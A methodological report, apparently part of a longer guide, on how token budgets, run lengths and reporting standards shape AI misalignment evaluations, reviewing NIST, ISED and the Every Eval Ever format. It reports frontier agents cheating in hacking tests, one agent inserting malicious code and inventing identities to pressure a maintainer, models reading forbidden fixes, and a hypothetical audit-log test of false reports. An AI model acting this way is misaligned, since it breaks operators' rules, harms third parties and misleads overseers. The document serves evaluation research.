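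This happens because longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts them off first. AISI estimates that one of its simulated network attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. However, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

### What the shared budget left unmatched

Even in this study, the Anthropic models ran at "xhigh" reasoning effort and the OpenAI models at "high", with a shared limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. Since OpenAI's interface doesn't accept a token allowance, it isn't clear how the limit constrained the GPT models. Comparisons between successive models from one developer are therefore less confounded by reasoning settings than comparisons between Anthropic and OpenAI models.

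Most runs also stopped long before the token cap. Without feedback, at least 92% of runs on four of the five benchmarks ended because the model kept repeating an answer. On TerminalBench, 34.5% used their whole token budget. Two models given the same budget in a misalignment test could likewise have very different numbers of opportunities to misbehave.

The same total can also go to one long run or several short ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, dividing the budget among ten runs and counting a success in any of them raised the average solve rate from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, the rate rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%. "Ten million tokens per scenario" therefore doesn't fully describe a test unless the evaluator also states how many runs shared them.

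### Tokens, steps, money or time

Evaluators don't agree on a unit for budgets, and a cap on tokens favours different models than a cap on turns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that AISI capped its runs at 50 million tokens, while its partner Irregular capped its own at 1,000 turns.

| Unit | Models it favours | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Those that write little, or whose tokeniser fits more text into each token | A token is not the same amount of text for every model |
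| Steps | Those that reason at length or do several things in one step | One step may be a single command or a whole program |
| Money | Cheap ones | Prices change, and resellers may charge different amounts |
| Time | Those on fast servers | Speed varies with demand |

A tokeniser is the software that cuts text into tokens, and developers use different ones. If model A's tokeniser produces 20% more tokens than model B's for the same text, an equal token budget covers about 17% less text for A.

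Counting all tokens also penalises verbose agents, though less than proportionally. The model processes the whole history again at every step, so if each step adds *a* tokens, *N* steps use roughly *aN*²/2 tokens in total. With a budget of 5 million tokens, an agent that adds 1,000 tokens per step gets about 100 steps, and one that adds 500 gets about 141. McFadyen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they converted published limits for SWE-Bench Pro into tokens. A cap of 50 turns corresponded to about 473,000 tokens and a cap of 250 turns to about 16 million, so five times as many turns used about 34 times as many tokens.

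How much a cap restricts a model also depends on both the cap's unit and the model's reasoning effort. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on tasks a model could solve at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost on SWE-Bench Pro rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high, and its average run grew from 14.7 model calls to 28.4. But turning reasoning off did not always save money. In one comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna cost 4.58 times as much with reasoning off as at low effort, and made 21.5 calls instead of 5.4. A cap on steps would therefore restrict Luna most with reasoning off, a setting in which a cap on reasoning tokens would have no effect.

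Measuring runs in money or time is most useful for questions about practical use. AISI's runs capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, which helps show who could afford to repeat them. Sun and colleagues priced the user's waiting time at the average American hourly wage, and it made up over 80% of the total cost of GPT-5.6 Terra's runs on TerminalBench. Neither unit is much use for measuring a model's propensities, because a price cut or a faster server would change the results without any change in the model.

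Steps are probably the best unit for comparing results on a misalignment test because each step is an opportunity to act. But evaluators can also set a generous cap in tokens, log the steps, cost and time of every run, and plot the results against any of them. Readers of published results can rarely choose the unit. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources, including benchmark papers, model cards and leaderboards, and found that 69% gave no token budget, 77% no time limit and 93% no cap on turns.

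### A longer run gives more chances to misbehave

A small token budget can hide misalignment as well as capability, because the run may end before the model has had a chance to misbehave. Misalignment is more likely to show up under a large budget, which gives the model more time.

As an illustration, suppose an agent has a constant chance h of a bad act at each step. The chance of at least one bad act in n steps is

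P(n) = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

With h = 0.5%, this is 18% for a 40-step run and 63% for a 200-step run. If model A finishes the job in 40 steps and model B takes 200, B's rate per run will be more than three times A's, even though the two are equally likely to misbehave at any given step.

The rate per step can be estimated by dividing the number of runs with a bad act by the number of steps at risk:

ĥ = D / Σᵢ Tᵢ

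Here D is the number of runs with at least one bad act, and Tᵢ is the number of steps in run i up to the first bad act, or to the end if there was none. In 100 runs of each model, one would expect about 18 bad runs in 3,640 steps at risk for A and 63 in 12,700 for B, which is about 0.5% per step for both.

The rate per step is better for comparing propensities, but it doesn't replace the rate per run. A business that gives an agent a job cares whether something goes wrong before the job is done, and B's slowness makes that more likely. Evaluators should report both rates and a curve showing the share of runs with a bad act by each step. The formula for S(t) gives this curve if sᵢ is 1 for a run with a bad act and κᵢ is the step of the first bad act. McFadyen and colleagues' rule of counting the best score in a run may overrate a model that finds the right answer and then abandons it. The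 equivalent rule for misconduct makes more sense, since a model that switches off the log has misbehaved even if it later switches it on again.

AISI's wording for its capability results is a good template for reporting misalignment results. AISI estimates that, in its test setup and with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes. A misalignment result could read, "In our scaffold, with a cap of 5 million tokens and runs of about 60 steps, the model made a false report in 6% of runs, or about once per 1,000 steps."

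### Where the constant-chance assumption fails

The assumption is convenient, but real agents probably often violate it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, similarly treats a constant, independent rate of ordinary errors as a useful starting point rather than an established law, because long runs tend either to go fine or to go badly wrong.

One reason is that some runs are more likely to include a bad act than others. Suppose 20% of runs have a 2.5% chance of a bad act at each step, perhaps because the agent misunderstood the task, and the rest have no chance of one. The average chance at the first step is again 0.5%. But the share of runs with a bad act is 13% after 40 steps and 20%, the maximum, after 200. Extrapolating from the first few steps would give 63% after 200 steps.

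Tests with a hostile user show how large this error can be. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), an automated attacker tried to lead agents into unsafe acts. With a limit of 4 turns, 43.3% of conversations turned unsafe. If the chance per turn were constant, 76% would have turned unsafe with a limit of 10 turns, but 49.4% did. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), which also used an adversarial user, found a steeper rise for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 12% with one turn to 41% over the full conversation. Part of the rise in such tests comes from the attacker adapting to the agent's replies. When the simulated user could not see those replies, GPT-4o's rate was 11% instead of 22%. The audit-log test has no attacker, so its curve might look quite different.

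The chance of a bad act can also rise during a run. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that break a safety rule they received many turns earlier, although nobody is trying to trick them, and reports a rate of 11.5% for GPT-5.5. Context compaction could make this worse, since a summary focused on the task may leave out a rule that hasn't come up recently. If the manager in the audit-log test forbids something halfway through, an evaluator should check whether the rule is still in the summary when the agent breaks it.

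In general, let hₜ be the chance of a bad act at step t if there has been none before. The chance of a clean run of n steps is

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

Shen and colleagues prove that a violation is almost certain eventually if hₜ, the chance of one at each step, stays above a series of values whose sum grows without limit. A constant chance of 0.5% meets this condition. If the chance starts at 0.5% and shrinks by 2% of its value at each step, the sum is only 0.25, and at most about 22% of runs will ever contain a violation. Short runs cannot show which of these two kinds of agent an evaluator is testing.

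Opportunities may also be concentrated in a few steps. In the audit-log test, the agent has no reason to touch the log until the move fails, and it can't misreport what it did until it writes to its manager. Averaging over 60 steps would combine these two risky moments with many harmless ones. In such a scenario, the rate per opportunity is more informative than the rate per step.

### Cheating in capability tests

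The best real data on misbehaviour in long runs comes from hacking tests that were not designed to measure it. In these tests, covered in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a model must find a hidden string in a simulated computer system within set limits. AISI counts a shortcut as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or against its rules, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the evaluator's own system. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. A model can cheat in this sense without meaning to deceive anyone, but breaking the operator's rules to finish a job is close to what the audit-log test is designed to detect.

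All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear trend with capability. It considers these rates lower bounds because its monitor, a language model that reads the transcripts, may have missed some attempts.

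AISI reports these rates per run and does not break them down by token budget or number of steps, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.4 was more likely than Mythos Preview to cheat at any given step or simply worked for longer. If both models had the same constant chance of cheating at each step, GPT-5.4's runs would have to be about 1.9 times as long to explain the whole gap. AISI's monitor labels individual actions as well as whole runs, so AISI could probably calculate rates per step from data it already has.

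Sun and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this calculation. The software repositories in SWE-Bench Pro contain the official fix in their history, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high effort. Runs were about twice as long at extra high effort. If the model were equally likely to look up the fix on every call, the longer runs would raise the rate only to about 28%. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from a change in how the model approaches the tasks, although the run lengths were averaged over a different selection of tasks. Reading the history may not have broken any rule, so this is evidence about shortcuts more than about misalignment.

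A more serious case shows that bad acts can depend on one another. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking test in July 2026, with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. If those 17 had been distributed at random across the 43 runs, we would expect them to occur in about 14.

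The runs were not independent either. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. The usual confidence intervals would be too narrow for data like this. Counting only the first bad act in each run deals with clustering within a run, but preventing one agent from influencing the next requires isolating the runs.

Cheating can also distort the capability curves, since a larger budget gives a model more time to find a forbidden shortcut. METR (2026) estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon for a 50% chance of success on software tasks was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those runs, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

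Even with matched budgets, testers would also need to match the instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three prompts. Cheating fell from 33.0% with the ordinary prompt to 8.5% with one that listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. For four models, however, an anti-cheating prompt increased cheating.

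## What official guidance asks evaluators to report

Two groups can match their settings only if each knows the other's, and published reports often omit them. In 2026, several governments issued guidance on what evaluators should disclose, most of it about capability tests. The most detailed checklist for outside testers comes from an international network of government institutes, and it explicitly excludes propensity evaluations and agentic evaluations. Most misalignment tests fall into at least one of these categories, and the audit-log test falls into both. Misalignment testers therefore have to adapt guidance written for a different purpose.

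### What the Network's document leaves out

*Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises third-party evaluators on running existing automated tests, in which software or a judge model scores the answers. The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

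The Network excludes six kinds of evaluation from its scope. One is propensity evaluations, which measure "how likely AI models or systems are to behave or respond in certain ways". This includes any misalignment test, even a single written question about whether the model would lie. Another is agentic evaluations, which cover tool use and long tasks. The Network says many of its practices also apply to agentic evaluations, and it refers readers to four other publications for matters such as scaffold design. It offers no similar advice for propensity evaluations, although it may return to the excluded areas in future.

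The document also doesn't cover how to build a new evaluation. Misalignment testers usually write their own scenarios, and the results can depend heavily on which model they were testing as they wrote, as with OpenAI's scheming test.

### How far NIST's draft reaches

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2) on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary and apply to AI agents as well as language models. Agents are one of the two areas that the Network excludes.

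The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 concentrates on capabilities and covers misalignment tests only by extension. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission by researchers at Princeton University, quotes the draft's statement that "many practices also apply to evaluating other behavioral properties of models". NIST's example of such a property is robustness, but a tendency to deceive is also a behavioural property, so a misalignment tester can reasonably use the draft.

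NIST appears not to have finalised the draft by early December 2026. The Network was still citing the January version in July. NIST's list of recent updates from the centre that wrote the draft includes AI 800-3 and AI 800-4 but no final AI 800-2. That absence is weak evidence, because the list also omits the January draft.

That centre, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now has a new name and description, given in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its evaluations of national security risks are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The description mentions covert, malicious behaviour only in connection with adversaries' systems.

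The centre said when it released AI 800-2 that it expected to write guidelines for other types of evaluation. NIST has since released two more drafts, neither aimed specifically at misalignment. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the August draft, AI 200-2, as a four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own assessments. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the other draft on 24 November. That draft is about how much AI improves people's ability to do things, and is open for comment until 22 February.

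### Which settings each checklist names

NIST's draft divides an evaluation into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and reporting the results. It asks evaluators to document their protocol settings, and those it discusses include the prompt format and the number of trials per question. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) adds reasoning effort, which comes up under cost, and internet access, which NIST considers especially consequential because a model might look up the answers. NIST also wants reports to include confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark measured.

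ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of the Canadian government's innovation department, is shorter than the Network's document but wider in scope. It sets out principles for evaluations of all kinds and mentions alignment as one of the things they assess, so its advice applies to misalignment tests, though it names few settings. The table compares the two documents.

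| Item | What the Network asks for | What ISED asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version | The version |
| Provider | The provider and any known details of how it runs the model | Not named |
| Prompts | Prompt templates | System and user prompts |
| Temperature, top_p, top_k | The values and the reasons for them | Temperature |
| Reasoning effort | The setting, next to the results | Not named |
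| Token budget | Not named | Not named |
| Tools and scaffold | Out of scope, apart from advice to disable internet access if the test doesn't need it | Not named |
| Safeguards | Whether they were on, why, and any attempts to bypass them | Not named |
| Repeated runs | The number of trials per question | Confidence intervals |
| Judge model | Its logs, and a check of its scores against people's | Its version and prompt, and how far people checked it |
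| Evaluator's interests | Not named | Any relationship with the developer |

ISED also asks for "any other settings that could modulate evaluation results", which in principle covers every gap in its column. This general clause is less useful than a list, because an evaluator who doesn't know that a setting matters won't report it. ISED does warn that complex systems can require a lot of detail.

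The most serious omission for misalignment tests is the token budget, since an agent with a small budget may stop before it has a chance to misbehave. The Network does mention inference scaling, the improvement in scores from larger budgets, but treats it as more relevant to the agentic tests it excludes.

The Network's list includes reasoning effort, but only as a setting. It would be better for evaluators to report the effort level in the request that actually reached the developer, along with the average number of reasoning tokens. These checklists give temperature more space than it now deserves.

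Other items on the Network's list also suit misalignment tests well. The Network tells evaluators to keep the exact version of the code and full logs of the model's inputs, outputs and interactions with its environment. It also tells them to label each log as coming from a debugging run, a development run or the final test. These labels matter for rare behaviours, because a few false reports from early trials could noticeably raise the published rate if they were counted. The Network also asks evaluators to report any evaluation awareness that the model puts into words, and warns that a model may notice the test without saying so.

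CAISI has a reporting template too, which ISED recommends as an example. ISED expects more evaluators to use such templates but wants the templates to stay flexible, because rigid rules could encourage gaming or limit new methods.

STREAM, an academic reporting standard from 2025, covers only the chemical and biological evaluations in developers' model reports. Its creators consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Developers can follow it when they write a report, and outsiders can use it to judge whether the report has enough detail to show how rigorous the tests were. It includes "gold standard" examples and a three-page form. Misalignment testers could borrow the format of this template more easily than its contents.

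Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the Network notes, a model evaluation has to be reproducible and have both internal and external validity (Appendix 3 of the Safety and Security chapter). For the audit-log test, internal validity would mean that the false reports came from the pressure in the scenario and not from, say, a broken email tool. External validity would mean that the model behaves similarly in real jobs. The test would be reproducible if a second group got a similar rate of false reports by following the same procedure, which requires the first group to share it. The Code applies to developers that sign it, not to independent testers.

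### Scoring must match, but prompts need not

The Network says that evaluators should always score different models' outputs in the same way, with the same criteria and graders, but that how strictly they should standardise prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test. If the aim is to find out what each model can do, each may need its own prompt, because a prompt that works badly for one model is poor evidence of that model's ability.

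In the audit-log test, the first rule means one judge model should apply one definition of a false report to every transcript. This is sensible but not enough. OpenAI used the same grader for every model in its jailbreaking test, and the grader still made more mistakes about Claude's refusals. The Network also advises checking the judge against human scores on a representative sample, which would help if the sample includes enough transcripts from each model.

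The second rule is harder to apply because a propensity has no best performance for an evaluator to aim at. Whether to measure ordinary or worst-case behaviour is disputed. The Network's distinction doesn't settle this, but it does give evaluators a reason to state their purpose before they defend their settings.

Any evaluator who adjusts prompts also risks mistaking chance variation for a real effect. Suppose someone tries 20 wordings of the audit-log prompt, with 50 runs each, and the true rate of false reports is 6% for every wording. The highest of the 20 observed rates will still be about 13% on average, so an evaluator who publishes it as the result for the most effective prompt will report about twice the true rate.

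The Network's remedy is to divide the test items into three separate sets. Evaluators look at 2 to 5 items by hand. As a rule of thumb, they use 70–80% of the items to tune prompts and settings and keep 20–30% for the final result. With 40 versions of the audit-log story, an evaluator might explore 2, tune on 28 and reserve 10. The Network also asks evaluators to record each change, why they made it and how it affected the results.

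This advice is about capability tests, but it would improve many misalignment tests. Testing on new scenarios would show whether a prompt that made a model lie during tuning has the same effect elsewhere. It wouldn't remove the bias from tuning on only one of the models.

### What evaluators should withhold

ISED recommends transparency by default but names three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold: data with dangerous content, attack methods that could help malicious users, and test questions that could end up in a model's training data and spoil the test.

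The third is the main concern for the audit-log test, as it is for Petri's public seeds. A model trained on the story might learn the approved response, and its rate of false reports could fall without any change in how it behaves in real jobs.

According to ISED, holding back a few examples isn't enough, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar training data. ISED thinks evaluators have to withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce the risk substantially, though the right amount is still under debate. It suggests using the withheld part as a control. If a later model does much better on the published versions of the audit-log story than on the withheld ones, and the two sets were equally difficult to begin with, the model has probably trained on the published ones.

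Secrecy conflicts with reproducibility, so ISED's guidance varies the amount of detail by audience. The public gets enough to understand the result. Trusted bodies, such as government institutes, can receive sensitive material under controls, and developers can receive the detailed findings they need to fix their models. An institute could then rerun the audit-log test and confirm the rate without publishing the scenarios.

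In black-box testing, an outside evaluator can keep a scenario secret from the public and other developers, but not from the model's own developer, because every prompt passes through that company's servers. Whether the scenario stays out of training then depends on how the company handles customer data.

### Criticism from the consultation

NIST accepted comments on AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* praises its structure but argues that NIST should treat reliability as its own objective alongside capability. The Princeton researchers who wrote it base this on a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with more than 500 benchmark runs and 12 measures of reliability. They report that between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly.

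The measures cover whether an agent behaves the same way each time (consistency), whether it copes with changed conditions (robustness), whether it can predict its own failures (predictability), and how much harm those failures cause (safety). The researchers object that NIST presents the number of trials mainly as a balance between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because an average can hide whether an agent fails the same tasks every time or different ones. The same argument applies to misconduct, but the Princeton study's five runs per task would be far too few to detect rare misbehaviour reliably.

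The researchers' other recommendations apply more directly to misalignment tests. They want reports to show the worst outcomes and the severity of failures as well as the average. NIST's draft describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, but the researchers want NIST to treat it as a prerequisite for assessing the safety of agents. In their own work, a language model checked each transcript for violations of fixed rules. In a simulated customer-service job, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which the final accuracy scores would not have shown. A judge in the audit-log test does similar work, and outsiders can't check its verdicts without the transcripts. But transcripts also contain the scenario, so publishing all of them would conflict with ISED's advice on contamination.

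The Box Commons, a little-known organisation, comes closest to identifying the gap for misalignment. In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), it asks NIST to recognise behavioural safety as a distinct area of evaluation. In *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a coalition of civil rights and civil society groups also supports the framework and hopes to see it expanded.

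NIST does not seem to have replied publicly to any of these comments. It said in advance that it did not plan to publish the feedback, so any response would probably appear only as changes in a final version. NIST's open questions include how to compare the results of different AI evaluations and how testing several models should differ from testing one.

### A disclosure record for the audit-log test

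The record below applies this guidance to a test of a fictional Model A that the tester also ran on a fictional Model B. It adds items that the official checklists omit, such as the token budget and the model against which the tester developed the scenarios. The label "Tester" marks fields that an outsider with an ordinary account can fill in.

| Field | Entry for Model A | Who can fill it in | Publish or withhold |
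|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Compare how often two models falsely report that the audit log ran all day | Tester | Publish |
| 2. Tester's interests | No funding from either developer | Tester | Publish |
| 3. Model, route and dates | model-a-2026-10-14; developer's own API; account opened in March 2026; runs from 9 to 12 November | Tester | Publish |
| 4. Changes to the service during the test | Unknown | Developer only | Publish |
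| 5. Scenario wording and files | 10 versions of the story, 40 runs each | Tester | Withhold; publish two tuning versions as examples |
| 6. Choice of scenarios | 30 other versions for exploration and tuning, all tried equally on Models A and B | Tester | Publish |
| 7. Text that the developer's servers add to the prompt | Unknown | Developer only | Publish if it poses no security risk |
| 8. Temperature, top_p, top_k | Not sent; the API accepts no other values than its defaults | Tester | Publish |
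| 9. Reasoning effort | "High" in the request that reached the API; average of 21,000 reasoning tokens per run | Tester, if the API reports the count | Publish |
| 10. Raw reasoning | Summaries only | Developer only | Withhold, since it would reveal the scenario |
| 11. Limits | 5 million tokens per run; 32,000 output tokens per call; 10 runs reached the token budget | Tester | Publish |
| 12. Scaffold and tools | Inspect's "react" agent, with version number; command line, files and email; no internet | Tester | Publish |
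| 13. Safeguards | Developer's defaults; 6 runs blocked | Tester for the blocks; developer only for how the filters work | Publish the count; withhold details that would help attackers |
| 14. Judge | Name, version and effort level; agreed with a human reader on 57 of 60 transcripts | Tester | Publish, but remove scenario details from the criteria |
| 15. Results | 24 false reports, 52 admitted violations, 308 runs with the log left on, 16 blocked or unfinished; possible test mentioned in 31 runs | Tester | Publish |
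| 16. Transcripts, judge logs and code | Complete set, with a fingerprint of the files | Tester | Withhold; share with a government institute |

The results give a false-report rate of 6%, or 24 in 400. If all 400 runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 4% to 9%. But they come from only ten versions of the story. Suppose the ten versions produced 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 false reports. The rates for the ten versions then have a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points, and an interval for the average over similar stories is

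6.0 ± 2.26 × 5.2/√10

or about 2% to 10%. The factor of 2.26 is the usual one for ten observations. The tester should publish the wider interval and the count for each version, which readers can use to see whether one story accounts for most of the misconduct. The counts don't reveal the wording.

The fingerprint in the last field is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the scenario files that changes if the files change. If the tester publishes the hash at the start, an institute that later receives the scenarios can confirm that they are the ones used to measure the published rate. A machine-readable format would make the other fields easier to compare across hundreds of tests.

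An outsider can complete most of the record. Only the developer can fill in three of the fields and explain how the safeguards work, because these concern what happened on its servers. Two of the three fields would take the developer little effort to fill in. It could state whether it changed the service between 9 and 12 November, and whether its servers added any instructions about honesty or following rules to the tester's prompt, without releasing the model's weights or the exact text of the instructions.

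## Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards: a shared format for results

A disclosure record like the one for Model A helps a reader judge one result, but to compare hundreds of results, researchers need records that software can read. In February 2026, the EvalEval Coalition, a network of more than 500 people who work on AI evaluation, launched Every Eval Ever, a format for such records. In June it launched Evaluation Cards, a website that displays the records and flags missing settings. Both mostly cover capability benchmarks, but the format can also hold much of a misalignment result.

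### What a record contains

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer that translates results from harnesses, leaderboards and papers into one layout, rather than another harness. Each record is a JSON file, which is plain text with named fields. Its main blocks give the source of the result, the model and how the evaluator accessed it, the generation settings, and the scores with instructions for reading them. The instructions matter because 0.31 would be a good score on a toxicity test, where lower is better, but a poor one on a coding test.

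In simplified form, a record for the test of Model A would look like this:

```
source_metadata      source_type: evaluation_run
                     evaluator_relationship: third_party
eval_library         name: inspect_ai
model_info           id: company-a/model-a-2026-10-14
                     inference_platform: company-a
generation_config    max_tokens: 32000
                     reasoning_effort: high
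evaluation_results   evaluation_name: audit-log false reports
                     lower_is_better: true
                     score: 0.06
                     n_samples: 400
```

There is no temperature because the tester did not send one.

An optional second file holds the evidence behind the score, with one line per sample. Each line contains the prompt, answer and score for a simple question, or the whole sequence of messages, including tool calls, for an agent. A tester who wants to keep the audit-log scenarios secret can leave this file out. The main record has a field for the file's checksum, which could serve as the fingerprint in Model A's disclosure record. But the project's validation software checks that every file a record mentions is present, so a tester who withholds the file would probably have to enter the checksum as an additional detail.

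Few evaluators would fill in such records by hand, so Batzner and colleagues provide converters for HELM, lm-eval and Inspect. The Inspect converter copies the judge model and its prompt, the tools, the limits and the reason each run stopped. It takes the settings from Inspect's log, so it presumably also copies the log's ambiguities, such as a "max" effort level that was sent to Google as "high".

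Nobody can edit the contents of a record once the project has accepted it. A correction is a new record that links to the old one. If two groups get different results on the same test, the database keeps both.

### Different scores on nominally the same test

The best-known case is Meta's LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7% on the general-knowledge test MMLU in HELM and 48.8% in lm-eval. In 2023, Hugging Face traced the gap to the harnesses, and Batzner and colleagues cite it as a reason to record which harness produced a score. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* says it is not uncommon for scores on nominally identical tests to differ by as much as 20 points.

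Sometimes only the arithmetic differs. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. One common script divides the model's total prediction error L by the number of tokens, while lm-eval divides it by the number of words:

token perplexity = e^(L / tokens), word perplexity = e^(L / words)

Batzner and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. For OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, the figures are 10.86 and 12.29. Llama's perplexity is therefore about 50% lower than OPT's per token but only 28% lower per word. "Misbehaviour rate" could cause the same confusion if one group measures it per run and another per step.

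Batzner and colleagues also reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three older open-weight models and compared the scores with HELM's official ones, example by example. They matched examples by a hash of the prompt and reference answer, which worked for 39 of the 42 model-benchmark combinations. The other three all involved one benchmark, where the official run and the rerun had each selected 1,000 examples with the same recipe, random seed and ID numbers. The two sets had no examples in common because a different version of a data-handling library had put the rows in a different order. Matching the results by ID number would have compared answers to different questions.

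On another benchmark, all the official answers from the model Pythia were blank. Pythia had begun each one with a line break, which HELM treated as the signal to stop and then scored the blank answer as 0. In the rerun, which used different software to serve the model, the answers contained text and some earned points. The same fault in a misalignment test could make a model appear perfectly behaved.

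On a third benchmark, which used a temperature of 1, about 92% of the scores matched. Some disagreement is normal when answers are random. If an answer has probability p of scoring 1, two independent runs agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If false reports occurred independently in two groups' runs, at a rate of 6% in every scenario, the groups would still agree on about 89% of transcripts. High agreement between transcripts is therefore weak evidence that a rare behaviour has replicated, and it is better to compare the rates.

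### Settings missing from published results

In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) combined Every Eval Ever's records with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. Their collection covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. For each combination of model, benchmark and metric, they checked whether the minimum settings needed to rerun the test were recorded. These were the temperature and the cap on output, plus the agent's plan and limits for agent tests.

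| What was missing | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| At least one required setting | 96.5% |
| Cap on output | 95.6% |
| Temperature | 93.9% |
| Agent's plan and limits | 100% of agent tests |

Only 1,763 of the 50,461 combinations passed. Developers' own reports were less complete than outsiders'. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% on average.

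These figures probably overstate how much evaluators leave undisclosed, because a setting can be public but missing from the database. As of May, about 71% of the results in Every Eval Ever came from alphaXiv, a site for reading research papers, and anyone collecting scores from papers can easily miss a temperature reported in an appendix. Temperature is also a poor criterion for many current models, which reject or ignore the setting.

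The EvalEval Coalition has since changed the check. Its *How the four signals are computed* lists eight items: decoding (temperature or a related control), reasoning budget, output length, harness, harness version, context handling, test set and number of attempts. This list is much closer to what a misalignment tester needs, but the check is easy to pass because an item counts as disclosed if any one of its fields has an entry. For example, "reasoning: true" is enough for the reasoning budget, without an effort level or token count.

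The new check can also penalise disclosure. It looks for context handling and attempts only if something in the record indicates that the test involved an agent. An evaluator who names the scaffold must therefore report both to pass, while one who omits it may not have to.

By this check, 78% of 134,652 results lacked at least one item on 11 November 2026, according to EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*. Output length was missing from 77% and decoding from 76%. The fall from 96.5% to 78% doesn't show that reporting has improved, because both the check and the collection changed.

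### When reported scores disagree

Evaluation Cards flags a result if different reports of it satisfy

(highest score − lowest score) / (range of the scale) > 0.05

Ghosh and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, so there is usually nothing to compare. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same metric, and 94 of these (51.9%) exceeded the threshold. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a mathematics test, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations.

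Some of the disagreements may not be real. On the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the website listed two scores for Llama 3.2, 20.9% from one organisation and 61.8% from another. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different ones. The software that matches names across sources also makes mistakes, and was right 77.4% of the time in a sample of 200 benchmark names.

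Like the 5% rule in Inspect Evals, this threshold is too coarse for rare misbehaviour. It also doesn't account for sampling error. If two groups each ran 50 trials of a model that misbehaves in 6% of trials on average, their results would differ by more than 5 percentage points about 30% of the time by chance.

### The decision to allow blank fields

Every Eval Ever requires a source, a harness, a model and a result, but generation settings are optional. Batzner and colleagues made them optional so that the database could include existing results that a stricter standard would exclude. Requiring results to pass Ghosh and colleagues' first check would have excluded 96.5% of their collection.

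The coalition also treats missing information as useful. EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* says "Gaps are data" and rules out filling them by guesswork. Evaluation Cards gives no grades, but each model's page has a badge showing the share of its results that have a documented setup. EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* gives an example of 36% (14 of 39 results) and advises developers to treat a low figure as a backlog. The badge may embarrass some developers into reporting more.

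So far there is little sign that it has. In the May data, the field for the platform that served the model was blank or "unknown" for about 98% of results. Blanks are also ambiguous. A blank temperature could mean that the evaluator forgot to report it, left it at the default or had no way to set it, and someone repeating the test needs to know which.

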